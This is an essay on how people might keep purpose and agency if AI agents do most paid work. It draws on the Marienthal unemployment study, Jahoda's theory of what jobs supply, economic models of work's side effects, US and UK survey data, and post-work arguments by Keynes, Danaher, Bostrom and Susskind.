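# Human purpose and agency when AI agents do most of the work

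## What work gives people besides pay, and how much work AI agents now do

Paid work gives most adults their income, but also a routine, company outside the family, social standing and some reason to feel useful. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, have begun to do many of the tasks that people do for pay. If agents came to do most of them, a government could replace the lost wages with cash. It is much less clear what would replace the other benefits of work, or how much control people would keep over their own lives and societies once employers no longer needed their labour. Nobody has lived in such an economy, but researchers have studied people who lose their jobs for almost a century, and much of their thinking draws on a study of one Austrian village.

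### The unemployed village

Marienthal was a village of 1,486 people near Vienna that had grown up around a textile factory. The factory shut in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and demolition began within days. A team of Viennese researchers arrived at the end of 1931. Their study, *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), found that 367 of the village's 478 families had nobody in work. Nearly all of these families lived on unemployment relief, with roughly a quarter of their former income.

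The researchers wanted to combine statistics with the detail that a visitor learns only by living among people. Lotte Danziger, a young psychologist, stayed in the village from early December to mid-January, and colleagues came and went until May 1932, for about 120 working days in all. Nobody was to be there only to observe, so the team handed out about two hundred pieces of clothing, taught a course in pattern design and held a free medical clinic on Saturdays, taking notes throughout. They kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent each hour of one day. They also collected records from the library, the clubs and the co-operative store.

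The hourly sheets became the best-known part of the study. One 33-year-old man wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for the hour from ten to eleven and left the next hour blank. In the afternoon he recorded a full hour for the walk home from a park about 300 yards away. The researchers sorted a hundred men by how they mainly spent each half of the day. They counted 35 as idle in the morning and 41 in the afternoon, and about 15 more played cards or chess at the Workmen's Club. They also found that 88 men in a hundred did not wear a watch.

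Towards the end of the fieldwork, someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so the team secretly timed them from a window. Of the 33 men who walked without stopping, 18 went at about two miles an hour, while only four of the 17 women were that slow. In a separate count, 46 of 68 men stopped at least twice over about three hundred metres, compared with five of 32 women. Jahoda and colleagues attributed the gap to housework. The women cooked and mended clothes on a shrinking budget, so they were unpaid but not really unemployed. Many still wanted the factory back, although they had once done the same housework on top of an eight-hour shift. One 29-year-old said the wage was only part of the reason, because shut up at home by herself, "one isn't really alive."

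People also took less part in public life. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had dropped its borrowing charge and just acquired a second collection. Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, the demanding daily of the Social Democrats, fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, though it cost more than twice what unemployed readers paid for the *Arbeiterzeitung*. From 1927 to 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost 33% of its local members, the German nationalist athletic club 52% and the glee club 62%. Cost can hardly explain these losses, since the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. Membership of the cremation society, which saved families the expense of a funeral, grew by 19%.

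Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The newspaper and club figures start two years before the closure, and the glee club drew its members mainly from office staff, who left the village when the factory shut. About sixty people, probably the more energetic ones, had emigrated before the team arrived. The law also enforced some of the idleness, because anyone who did any paid work lost their relief. The authorities cut off one man for earning a little by playing his mouth organ. The decline was also uneven. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people were in a panic, and ten in 1930. In a foreword to the 1971 English edition, Lazarsfeld conceded that the team had never set out its sampling procedures and had probably never had very good ones. Despite these objections, independent records show the same pattern, in which people who had been keen readers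 and joiners read less and joined less when they had far more free time.

### Jahoda's theory of what a job supplies

Over the following decades, Jahoda developed these observations into a theory, the latent deprivation model. She borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest function, the benefit people intend to get from it, and its latent functions, which are unintended benefits. In Jahoda's account, a job has one manifest function, pay, and five latent ones. The definitions below follow *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023), with examples added for illustration.

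| Function | What the job supplies | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Income (manifest) | Money to live on | A nurse's salary covers the rent |
| Time structure (latent) | A fixed order to the day, the week and the year | A bus driver on the six o'clock shift goes to bed early and looks forward to Saturday |
| Social contact (latent) | Regular dealings with people outside the family | A warehouse worker eats lunch with colleagues he would never have met otherwise |
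| Collective purpose (latent) | A part in something larger than oneself that is useful to others | A technician at a waterworks knows that the town drinks what the plant cleans |
| Status (latent) | Respect from other people and from society at large | A woman at a party says she is an electrician, and people know where to place her |
| Activity (latent) | Tasks that somebody else sets and expects to see done | A clerk who would rather stay in bed gets up and answers the post |

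Jahoda thought that each of the five meets a psychological need, and that people suffer when the need goes unmet. A choir or a football club could provide most of them too. Her more contentious claim was that a job provides them reliably because it imposes them from outside. Schools train children from kindergarten onwards to live by somebody else's timetable. Adults who have always lived that way are poor at making their own, and Jahoda assumed that they tend towards idleness unless other people set them goals. Because they need the wage, they turn up even on days when they don't feel like it, and they get the latent benefits as a by-product. A volunteer can stay at home on those days, so she thought that hobbies and voluntary work help but seldom replace a job completely. *Unemployment and well-being*, Burchell and Wood's review of the debate, quotes what she wrote in 1982 about the supporting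 frame that social norms provide: "There are at all times only a few who can manage without it."

Critics have challenged Jahoda on the quality of jobs. If any job meets the five needs, a government can justify bad jobs as good for the people who do them, and Burchell and Wood report that people used such arguments to defend removing labour protections. Jahoda had acknowledged the problem at least once, noting that a timetable can be too rigid, a purpose unclear or unacceptable, and a task boring or exhausting.

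Jahoda maintained that these needs are lasting features of human beings, and that rituals and religious and community practices met them before there were employers. But she also described how schools and families instil the need for punctuality and a full day, and Burchell and Wood think this second account is better. If the needs are permanent, a society without jobs must find another institution to meet them. If schools and employers produce the needs, a society without jobs might bring up children who do not miss jobs, though that would do little for adults whom the old system had already shaped.

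Psychologists have since tested the model in many surveys, and *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluated a job guarantee that the Austrian employment service introduced in the same municipality. Two rival explanations also have defenders. The agency restriction model, which grew out of the psychologist David Fryer's criticism of Jahoda, holds that unemployment hurts people mainly through lack of money, because a person who cannot count on paying next month's rent cannot plan and in time stops trying. *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) sets out this model alongside Jahoda's. The philosopher Jennifer Morton, in *Trapped in the Present*, makes a related argument about poverty in general, which she defines by the way it undermines a reasonable person's capacity to act for the future. The norm account attributes the harm to a social rule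 that able adults should work, so joblessness should hurt less where the rule is weaker. In support, Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, followed the same people through seven rounds of a survey and found that the unemployed reported higher well-being when more people in their region or household were also out of work, an effect that was far stronger for men.

Marienthal cannot settle the dispute, because its people lost their jobs and most of their income together. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, sorted the villagers by attitude and found that 14% were "unbroken", still hopeful and making plans, on an average of 34 schillings a month. The "resigned", 47%, had 30 schillings, and the "broken", 39%, had 23. The 11-schilling gap between the top and bottom groups would buy about seventeen kilos of cheap flour, which looks like evidence that money matters. Yet Jahoda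 and colleagues suspected that in towns where only some people had lost their jobs, despair would set in at a higher income, because people compare themselves with their neighbours. Their idea is close to the norm account and predates Clark's paper by seventy years.

The right policy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If lack of money causes most of the damage, a generous basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement) would prevent most of it. If the damage comes from shame, it should fade as joblessness becomes ordinary. If Jahoda was right, people who have plenty of money and feel no shame about not working could still lack structure in their days.

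### Purpose and agency

Purpose and agency are different. Purpose is a person's sense that what they do matters and is useful to others. It is close to Jahoda's collective purpose, and researchers can measure it by asking people. Agency is the ability to choose goals and affect outcomes. Individuals can have it, and so can a whole people, through votes, strikes and organisations. Asking people is a poor way to measure agency, because they can be wrong about how much control they have.

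People often have purpose or agency without the other. A conscript may feel a strong sense of purpose but decide nothing for himself. An heir may be able to do almost anything but think none of it worth doing. Someone who approves an AI agent's recommendations all day may feel in charge even though the outcome would be the same without her.

In Marienthal both purpose and agency declined. One man had sent 130 job applications in the early months of his unemployment, but by the year of the study he had stopped writing them and worried about the cost of stamps. While taking life histories, the team asked 57 people about the future. Fifteen had plans, and only one of those had done anything about them. Lazarsfeld later suggested calling the study's main finding "reduction of a man's effective scope", which describes lost agency more than lost purpose. The elections are also evidence of lost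 agency. Turnout stayed at 92% or above because Austrian law made voting compulsory, and the parties' shares hardly changed, but the membership and debate that had given those votes some weight dwindled.

Fryer objected that Jahoda's original list of five latent functions of work left out the human need to exercise agency. Jahoda partly conceded the point in 1986, when she wrote that a sixth item, personal control, was implicit in the other five. That is doubtful, because by her own account the five work by compulsion, and a job can supply all of them to somebody who has no say in anything.

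### How far delegation has gone

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI agent, whether or not a person still reviews the result. It has gone furthest in the companies that build the agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to the filing as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

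Writing code is only one part of an engineer's job, so Anthropic's figures for research and development as a whole are more informative. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, where "collaborating" means doing large pieces under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering inside the company.

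Few other employers look like this. Most people who want a job still have one, and agents have not yet taken over most paid tasks in any country, so all the evidence on what people would do then is indirect. It comes from people who are out of work while others have jobs, people who have retired at the usual age, people who receive money without working for it, and people who already delegate.

It is easy to slide from one of these groups to another, and three situations in particular get confused.

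Unemployed people, as usually defined, want paid work and are looking for it. They have typically lost their wage and their colleagues at the same time, and most people around them have jobs. Retired people have also left behind a work schedule and colleagues, but they have a pension, knew when they would stop, face no stigma for stopping, and can still call themselves teachers or printers. Because of these differences, Paul and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. Low scores on Jahoda's functions might reflect the absence of a job or something specific to unemployment, such as its stigma.

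An employee whose tasks have passed to agents, such as an engineer at Anthropic, keeps her salary, working hours, colleagues and job title. On Jahoda's list she has lost little, except perhaps some of the sense that she did the useful work herself. The psychologist Peter Warr extended the list in his 1987 vitamin model, and two of his additions, the opportunity for control and the use of one's skills, fit her case much better. She could lose much of both while still employed, so unemployment statistics would not record the loss.

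None of these people is in the same position as someone living in an economy run mostly by AI agents. That person might have a retired person's income and, like a retired person, not be blamed for not working, but be 25 with no career to look back on. Marienthal comes closer than most later research in that nearly the whole community lost its work at once and few villagers had an employed neighbour to envy. But so many villagers were hungry that it is a bad guide in that respect.

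## The case that paid work is hard to replace

Suppose that a government paid that 25-year-old a comfortable sum every month. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes a common reply to fears about lost meaning, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The 25-year-old could sing in a choir, coach a football team or learn Greek. Those who think paid work is hard to replace agree that these activities are worth doing, but they doubt that most people would keep them up for years or that together they would replace a job.

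### Compulsion and bundling

The doubt that people would keep up unpaid activities rests on Jahoda's point about compulsion. A man with a basic income might promise to help at a food bank on Tuesdays. One Tuesday it rains and he has slept badly, so he stays in bed. The food bank manages without him, and the next wet Tuesday is easier to miss. He has to make the effort that morning, but the benefits (a routine, people who know him, a feeling of being useful) build up over months, so no single absence seems to matter much. By spring he no longer goes, though he never decided to stop. An employee with the same character would have gone to work after the same bad night. The villagers who dropped out of Marienthal's clubs behaved rather like this man, but they were also poor and demoralised, so their case is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

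A job also provides its benefits together. A gym class has a timetable, but nobody depends on the people who attend it. A pub offers company, and an online course sets tasks. Someone without a job has to combine several such activities, get through the awkward start of each, and keep them all going. In a job, the benefits reinforce each other. An electrician's shift starts at seven because customers need power, she sees the same colleagues because they share the shift, and they respect her because she is good at something people need. Her wage adds to this by showing that somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it.

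Some unpaid roles come close to this. A volunteer lifeboat crew has a rota, close companions, local prestige and an obviously useful purpose, and looking after small children involves more compulsion than most jobs. So a wage can't be what makes these features occur together. In these roles, as in jobs, somebody would suffer if the person didn't turn up. That makes such roles scarce, because a town needs only so many lifeboat volunteers, and machines that can do paid work can probably do some of the unpaid work too.

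The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that AI could weaken the alternatives to work while it removes jobs. AI can make someone irrelevant just by being adequate and cheaper, and Frey thinks losing one's place to something merely good enough is different from losing it to something extraordinary. AI entertainment and companions could also take up hours that would otherwise go to clubs and friends, since a chatbot, unlike a friend, never needs favours such as a lift to the hospital. And because people tend to value having struggled towards a goal, assistants that remove the struggle from everything might also remove some of the satisfaction.

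Frey thinks people will carry on with an activity after machines surpass them only if it is social and physical and has a tradition of amateur practice. He accepts that this is true of running, cooking, live music and chess. People went on playing chess after computers surpassed them, so it is the usual counterexample to the claim that paid work is hard to replace. Back-office accounting has no tradition of amateur practice, and an accountant whose sense of worth came from professional standing could not carry on as a hobbyist. Frey also doubts that free time would bring back the close communities of preindustrial life, which rested on religion, kinship obligations and people's inability to move away, and were sometimes oppressive.

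Frey proposes what he calls "meaning infrastructure", institutions where people earn a voice by showing up reliably and status by mentoring others. These would provide some of the discipline of a job. Unions, churches and professions took a long time to develop such arrangements, so Frey thinks societies can replace paid work as a source of meaning but will have to build the replacement deliberately.

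His argument is stronger than his evidence. He cites a cross-country analysis by Betsey Stevenson of the University of Michigan, in which reported meaning does not rise with income the way life satisfaction does. He also points to Sweden, which has a strong welfare state and very high life satisfaction, but where younger adults find less meaning in their lives than older ones. Sweden may show that prosperity does not guarantee meaning, but most Swedish adults have jobs, so we can't learn from it how people's sense of meaning would change if jobs disappeared.

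### Why a society might give up work too quickly

Work also affects people other than the worker. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call such an effect an externality when no market price reflects it. For example, colleagues enjoy each other's company, and an economy full of satisfactory jobs tends to be politically stable, but nobody keeps a job for the sake of political stability. An internality is an effect on the worker herself that she fails to take into account. In Korinek and Juelfs's example, which is close to Jahoda's thinking, a man without structure spends his days lonely, although he would be happier in a job with a regular schedule and some company.

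The two effects work together in the hypothetical case of a receptionist. AI agents can do most of her tasks so cheaply that her work is now worth only £200 a month to an employer, and a basic income covers her living costs whether she works or not.

| Per month | What she counts | True value to her | True value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| Routine, company, feeling useful | £100 | £250 | £250 |
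| Benefit to colleagues and neighbours | £0 | £0 | £150 |
| Free time given up | −£500 | −£500 | −£500 |
| Balance | −£200 | −£50 | +£100 |

She looks at the first column and resigns. She would still have resigned if she had judged her own benefits correctly, because the balance for her alone is slightly negative. But with the benefit to other people included, her working was worth £100 a month more than her staying at home. Her employer has no reason to prevent this loss either. If an agent saves the firm £10 a month, the firm will replace her, because the loss to her colleagues and neighbours doesn't appear in its accounts.

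Korinek and Juelfs derive the subsidy that would correct the worker's decision:

s = [ᾱ·x̄′(ā) + α·x′(a) − α̂·x′(â)] / u′(c)

α is the non-monetary benefit that each unit of work brings the worker, α̂ is the benefit she thinks it brings, and ᾱ is what it contributes to benefits that everyone shares. The corresponding totals are a for her own benefits, â for her own benefits as she perceives them, and ā for the shared benefits. The functions x and x̄ convert those totals into well-being, and the prime marks mean "the effect of a little more". The first term is the extra value to other people, and the other two are the true extra value to her minus the value she perceives. Dividing by u′(c), the well-being she would get from one more pound, converts the result into money. For the receptionist, the monthly subsidy is £150 for the benefit to others plus £150 for the benefit she overlooks, and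 the total of £300 is enough to keep her at work.

The model assumes that shared benefits matter more when they are scarce and that an extra pound matters less to people who are already rich. Under these assumptions, the right subsidy rises as a society gets richer and works less, so the problem would be worst in an economy where agents did most of the work. The loss might also spread, because once the receptionist has left, the lunch table is emptier and the next person has less reason to stay. Korinek and Juelfs leave such interactions for a richer version of the model.

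The formula can also produce a tax, because some side effects of work are bad. Commuters slow each other down, and someone who works long hours to outrank his neighbours lowers their status by as much as he raises his own. Someone may also believe that his job is essential to his happiness when he would be happier at home with his family. If the bad effects outweigh the good ones, people already work too much and automation would benefit them. The model does not determine which effects are larger.

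Korinek and Juelfs themselves do not want governments to make benefits conditional on work. People disagree about which side effects of work are real, and there may be cheaper ways to provide company and stability than paying receptionists whom employers no longer need. In the long run they favour a basic income with no duty to work, and new customs and institutions that supply identity and social connections. But they accept that it may take a new generation to embrace such a life, and that governments might meanwhile support jobs for people who want them. Their disagreement with those who would protect paid work is therefore largely about timing. If jobs disappear over five years and the new institutions take fifty to develop, some people could spend most of their adult lives without either.

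### What people say they fear

Most Americans dislike the idea of a future with less work. Blue Rose Research polled a representative sample of just over 2,000 US adults on the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Teslo concludes that the public is rejecting AI even if it goes right.

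That reading may be too strong. In the same poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI. The three figures are so close that general hostility to AI could explain all of them. A person's answer about a world without work also depends on what she imagines living on. Unless the question specifies how people would support themselves, some will say no because they expect to be poor.

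*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, a survey of US adults published in October 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. It also found that 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle and 62% expected most of the available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling, so people fear for the quality of the remaining work as well as its quantity. Among those who had used a chatbot in the previous week, 80% still expected a net loss of jobs.

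Of the respondents, 65% agreed that people would lose dignity and a reason to feel useful if AI took some of the meaning out of work. The statement is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still think AI will make work more interesting, but the result does show that most Americans connect work with dignity. In addition, 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their own sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same about their role in the family.

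The form of the question makes a large difference. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an earlier Elon survey, from May 2026, in which respondents had to choose between two statements. In that survey, 64% chose the statement that AI will replace people in most tasks and so "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life", while 36% chose the statement that AI will free people from most routine tasks and help them find greater purpose. The statements differ in what AI does as well as in how people fare, and respondents could not answer that purpose would stay about the same. The October survey asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives in five years' time. Only 34% said harder and 26% said easier, and a large share gave neither answer.

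People also worry more about workers in general than about themselves. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of US workers thought technology might make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 83% who expect a net loss of jobs. Even fewer had lost a job to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) put the share at about 3%, based on a poll of 1,250 employed adults. The poll misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another, so the true share is probably higher, though hardly as high as 27%.

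Surveys like these are good evidence of what people value and what they might vote against. Americans also tend to prefer job creation to income support as a response to AI, which Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, takes as a sign that they fear losing a social role and not just a paycheck. Surveys are poor evidence of how people would feel after ten years without work, because hardly any respondents have tried it with an adequate income and neighbours in the same position, and many may not be able to picture it. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* collected written answers from nearly 1,000 registered voters on how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI does more of the work. Many named other jobs, in care or the skilled trades, and only some questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all. The question tied purpose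 to earning a living, which probably made life without paid work harder to picture.

### Dull, harmful and useless jobs

These arguments may overstate the value of employment. Many jobs are tedious, some do harm, and according to a popular theory, a great many are "bullshit jobs" that even the people who do them consider pointless. If that is true, most people would lose little besides their wages if AI agents took over their work.

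The UK's Skills and Employment Survey 2024 tested the last of these claims on 5,465 workers aged 20 to 65. About half answered in person, mostly in 2024, and the rest answered online in 2023. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report in *What Makes Work Meaningful?* how often these workers had each of three feelings.

| Feeling | Always or most of the time | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| A job well done | 68% | 6% |
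| Doing useful work | About 75% | 5% |
| A sense of belonging | About 67% | 11% |

One worker in twenty rarely or never felt useful. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because only 32% of the people selected for the face-to-face survey took part and the survey excluded workers who had already quit a pointless job. But it would have to be far higher for the theory to hold.

Tedium is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues divided the workers into thirds by how much their job let them use their skills. In the top third, 42% always felt they were doing useful work, compared with 16% in the bottom third. Support from managers made a similar difference, with 44% of the best-supported third always feeling useful and 19% of the least-supported. Care workers scored highest on an index of all three feelings, and sales and customer service staff were among the lowest. Pay made almost no difference,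 and the best-paid third were slightly less likely than the worst-paid to always feel useful.

The survey can't detect harm to other people because it only records how workers feel about their jobs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of developing deepfakes to spread misinformation, which may take skill and creativity and be personally satisfying. Someone who does this work could truthfully report a job well done on the survey.

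A defender of paid work can concede much of this and still argue that even a dull job gets people out of bed and into contact with others. On Jahoda's account, a bored cashier therefore loses something when the shop closes. The market also doesn't ensure that the worst jobs go first. Korinek and Juelfs show that an ideal planner would phase out work starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. A firm automates whatever saves it money, and since pay is almost unrelated to meaning, the amount it saves by automating a job doesn't indicate whether people would miss that job.

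It is harder to explain why so many people say they would leave their jobs. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that 81% were satisfied with their jobs. He classed a third of workers as motivated mainly by the work itself, nearly a quarter by its social side, 17% by status and just over a quarter by money. Yet a majority would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. One explanation is that they like their jobs but would like their freedom more. The other is the internality described by Korinek and Juelfs, in which people overlook benefits that they will miss later. The second explanation is risky to rely on, because it lets defenders of work dismiss anyone who says they would be happy to stop. It can be tested by looking at how people fare after they stop working.

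## The case that people can live well without paid work

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought people would find it very hard to give up work but could learn to live well with very little of it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He expected a period of "technological unemployment", when machines would destroy jobs faster than employers found new uses for workers. In the long run, barring major wars and rapid population growth, he thought humanity would solve "the economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on.

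Keynes dreaded what might come next, because the struggle for subsistence had shaped human instincts and ordinary people might have to discard the habits of countless generations within a few decades. He predicted a general "nervous breakdown" and thought it was already common among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had their traditional tasks because of their wealth and had found nothing they enjoyed more. He also believed most of the rich had "failed disastrously" at leisure. But he meant rich people without "associations or duties or ties", which are close to the items on Jahoda's list.

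Keynes was hopeful because he expected the change to be gradual. One group after another would escape economic necessity, and with experience people would use their freedom better than the rich had. They would also stop admiring the love of money once it was no longer useful. In the meantime, most people would need some work to be content, so he suggested sharing the remaining work through three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

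People often cite Keynes's fifteen-hour week as a failed forecast. Project Syndicate (2014) noted that developed countries had become about as rich as he predicted, while most workers still put in around 40 hours. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), argued that much of the extra leisure came as longer retirement instead. But Keynes proposed the short week as a way to put off the problem of leisure, so its failure to arrive doesn't show that people couldn't cope with leisure. He also allowed that people might keep working because, while some needs, like food, are absolute, the desire to be better off than the neighbours may have no limit.

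### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, a law lecturer who writes on the philosophy of technology, thinks people should welcome the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, often in ways they don't notice. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but argues in *The Case Against Work*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, that work is "structurally bad". He means that the labour market in most developed countries has settled into a pattern that is very bad for many workers, and that technology is making it worse.

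One of Danaher's reasons is that employers have power over workers that people would not tolerate in a government. Employers can search bags, change shifts at short notice and monitor staff outside working hours. The insurance company Aetna paid its workers a bonus if they could prove that they slept at least eight hours a night. Even an employee with a kind boss has to keep the boss happy. Danaher also objects that firms have outsourced secure jobs to contractors and gig workers, and that work takes over people's minds in their free time. For example, students choose hobbies to impress employers. This is sensible for each student, but if all of them do it, nobody gains an advantage and they all lose free time.

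These complaints could equally support stronger employment law or shorter hours. A basic income might fix part of the problem while leaving jobs in place, because an employee who can afford to resign has less to fear from her boss. Danaher therefore needs a second claim, that life without work would be better than life with even a decent job. He argues that people with a fair share of the wealth from automation could pursue whatever they think worthwhile. He cites basic income experiments in which recipients did not become idle, though they lived in societies where most people still had jobs.

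Danaher sees a difficulty for people who would want to spend their free time making scientific discoveries or relieving suffering. Machines that could do most paid work could probably do these things better than people too. He once favoured enhancing humans with technology so that they could keep up, but he now thinks this may not work, and that if it did, it might draw people back into employment. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) recommends leaving such goals largely to machines and devoting life to family, friends and games.

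Danaher takes his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has a goal, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players who accept the rules for the sake of playing. A marathon runner wants to reach a point 42 kilometres away, the rules forbid taking a taxi, and she accepts them because otherwise there would be no race. Danaher adds that a game must serve no higher purpose and that its players must know this. The skills, friendships and disappointments that come from playing are still real. By this standard, making a table by hand is already close to a game, since a factory can make one more efficiently.

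Danaher's main argument for such a life is that it allows craftsmanship. A furniture maker who has to sell her tables may rush the joints to keep the price down, but without customers she can make each joint as well as she is able. He borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that virtues such as courage only make sense within particular activities, and that almost any activity can support them if people take it seriously. He also argues that people who don't need to please employers or clients live more freely, even if they spend much of their time idle. To the objection that players would compete for fame instead of money, he replies that amateurs already play every week with no prospect of fame.

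### When no human effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) describes a more extreme future, a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy", a fairly superficial problem. A society could deal with it by developing a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. "Deep redundancy" would affect unpaid activities too. In this table, the first two examples of deep redundancy come from Bostrom and the rest are illustrations.

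| Activity | If nobody needs a job | If no human effort is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Going for a run | It keeps the runner fit | Tiny robots could condition her body while she sleeps |
| Studying Greek | She has to study to learn the language | An AI could edit the language into her brain |
| Caring for a sick neighbour | He depends on her help | An AI could look after him better |
| Playing tennis with a friend | They play for fun | They still play for fun |

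Purpose is harder to find in the second world because the obvious replacements for a job are no longer needed either. Someone who has lost only her job can still be useful, so she can keep what Jahoda called collective purpose. Under deep redundancy, she could still take soup to her neighbour, but he would be no worse off if she stayed at home. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would not meet this condition.

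Bostrom replies that such lives could contain so much pleasure and beauty that they would be worth having even with less meaning. He adds that AI could design absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough for a meaningful life, even if a person produces none of it. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom neither explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning nor systematically defends his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom therefore shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in a world like this, but readers who share Metz's view have little reason to give it up.

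### Chosen difficulty and being needed

Danaher's and Bostrom's arguments both rely on people taking on difficulties they could avoid. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses the feeling of meaning with meaning itself. In its example, a warehouse manager finds his work meaningful because the trucks are real and other people's livelihoods depend on them. A perfect simulation of the warehouse might feel the same to him, but nobody would be relying on him.

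Danaher can answer that the manager's skill would be just as real in the simulation. This meets the objection that the simulation is fake, but not the point about livelihoods, since he agrees that the outcome of a game is trivial. The main disagreement is over whether a good life must include doing something that matters to someone else.

Games can provide some of this. If a Sunday football team's goalkeeper doesn't turn up, the other ten players have a worse morning, even though nobody had to arrange the match. In a more extreme example from Bostrom, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to climb for. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this as gimmicky and suggests that a contest a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be a more natural version. According to Arena Magazine's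 review *a solved world*, Bostrom also suggests a "gift of purpose" from a friend who requires you, personally, to do something.

The Everest pledge probably seems gimmicky because the sadness exists only to give the climber a reason to climb. Other needs for a particular person aren't contrived. A woman who wants her father at her wedding wouldn't accept a more charming guest in his place. Astral Codex Ten mentions a similar case from the book, a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. Machines can't take over these roles by being more competent, because competence isn't what the other person wants. But weddings and remembrance take up few hours, and a person with no family or close friends would have hardly any such roles.

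There is also a moral objection to holding on to useful work just to feel needed. Danaher points out that if self-driving cars really are safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving and put other people at risk. Similarly, if robotic boats could save more people than a volunteer lifeboat crew, it would be wrong for the crew to keep launching their own boat just because it gave them a sense of purpose. They could still race it against the next town's crew, where being slow would affect only the rowers. Perhaps the best argument for chosen difficulty is that it lets people struggle at something without harming others.

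The Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's book doubts that sport would survive in his utopia. If scientists could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much he would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense. That could well ruin elite competition, but most amateur runners already race knowing roughly how fast they will finish and that they won't win. The review prefers another of the book's suggestions, zones without the usual safety net, where a climber who falls could die. These would restore serious stakes, but it is unclear what rescuers should do if a fallen climber decides he wants help after all.

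### Work, income and meaning

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that work matters less to meaning than people assume. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies in which only 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their lives meaning, though work was among the three most common answers in twelve of the countries. When Elon University asked American workers directly about paid work, 70% called it very important to their sense of meaning. The 25% figure is much lower partly because that survey's question was open-ended.

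Susskind also cites a British finding that almost 40% of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Yet only 5% of workers in the UK's 2024 skills survey said they rarely or never felt useful. The wording may explain much of the difference, because a waiter can feel useful to his customers without thinking his work makes a meaningful contribution to the world.

The link between paid work and respect has changed over time. Ancient Thebes had a law that barred men from public office until they had kept out of trade for ten years, and Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman was ignoble. These examples show that a society can honour people who don't do paid work, but not that everyone could live that way, since slaves did much of the work that supported Greek citizens.

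Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but isn't necessary, and many people already find meaning in unpaid care, volunteering and hobbies. He adds that evidence from societies organised around jobs may not apply to one where most adults have no job, which weakens confident predictions of both disaster and easy adaptation.

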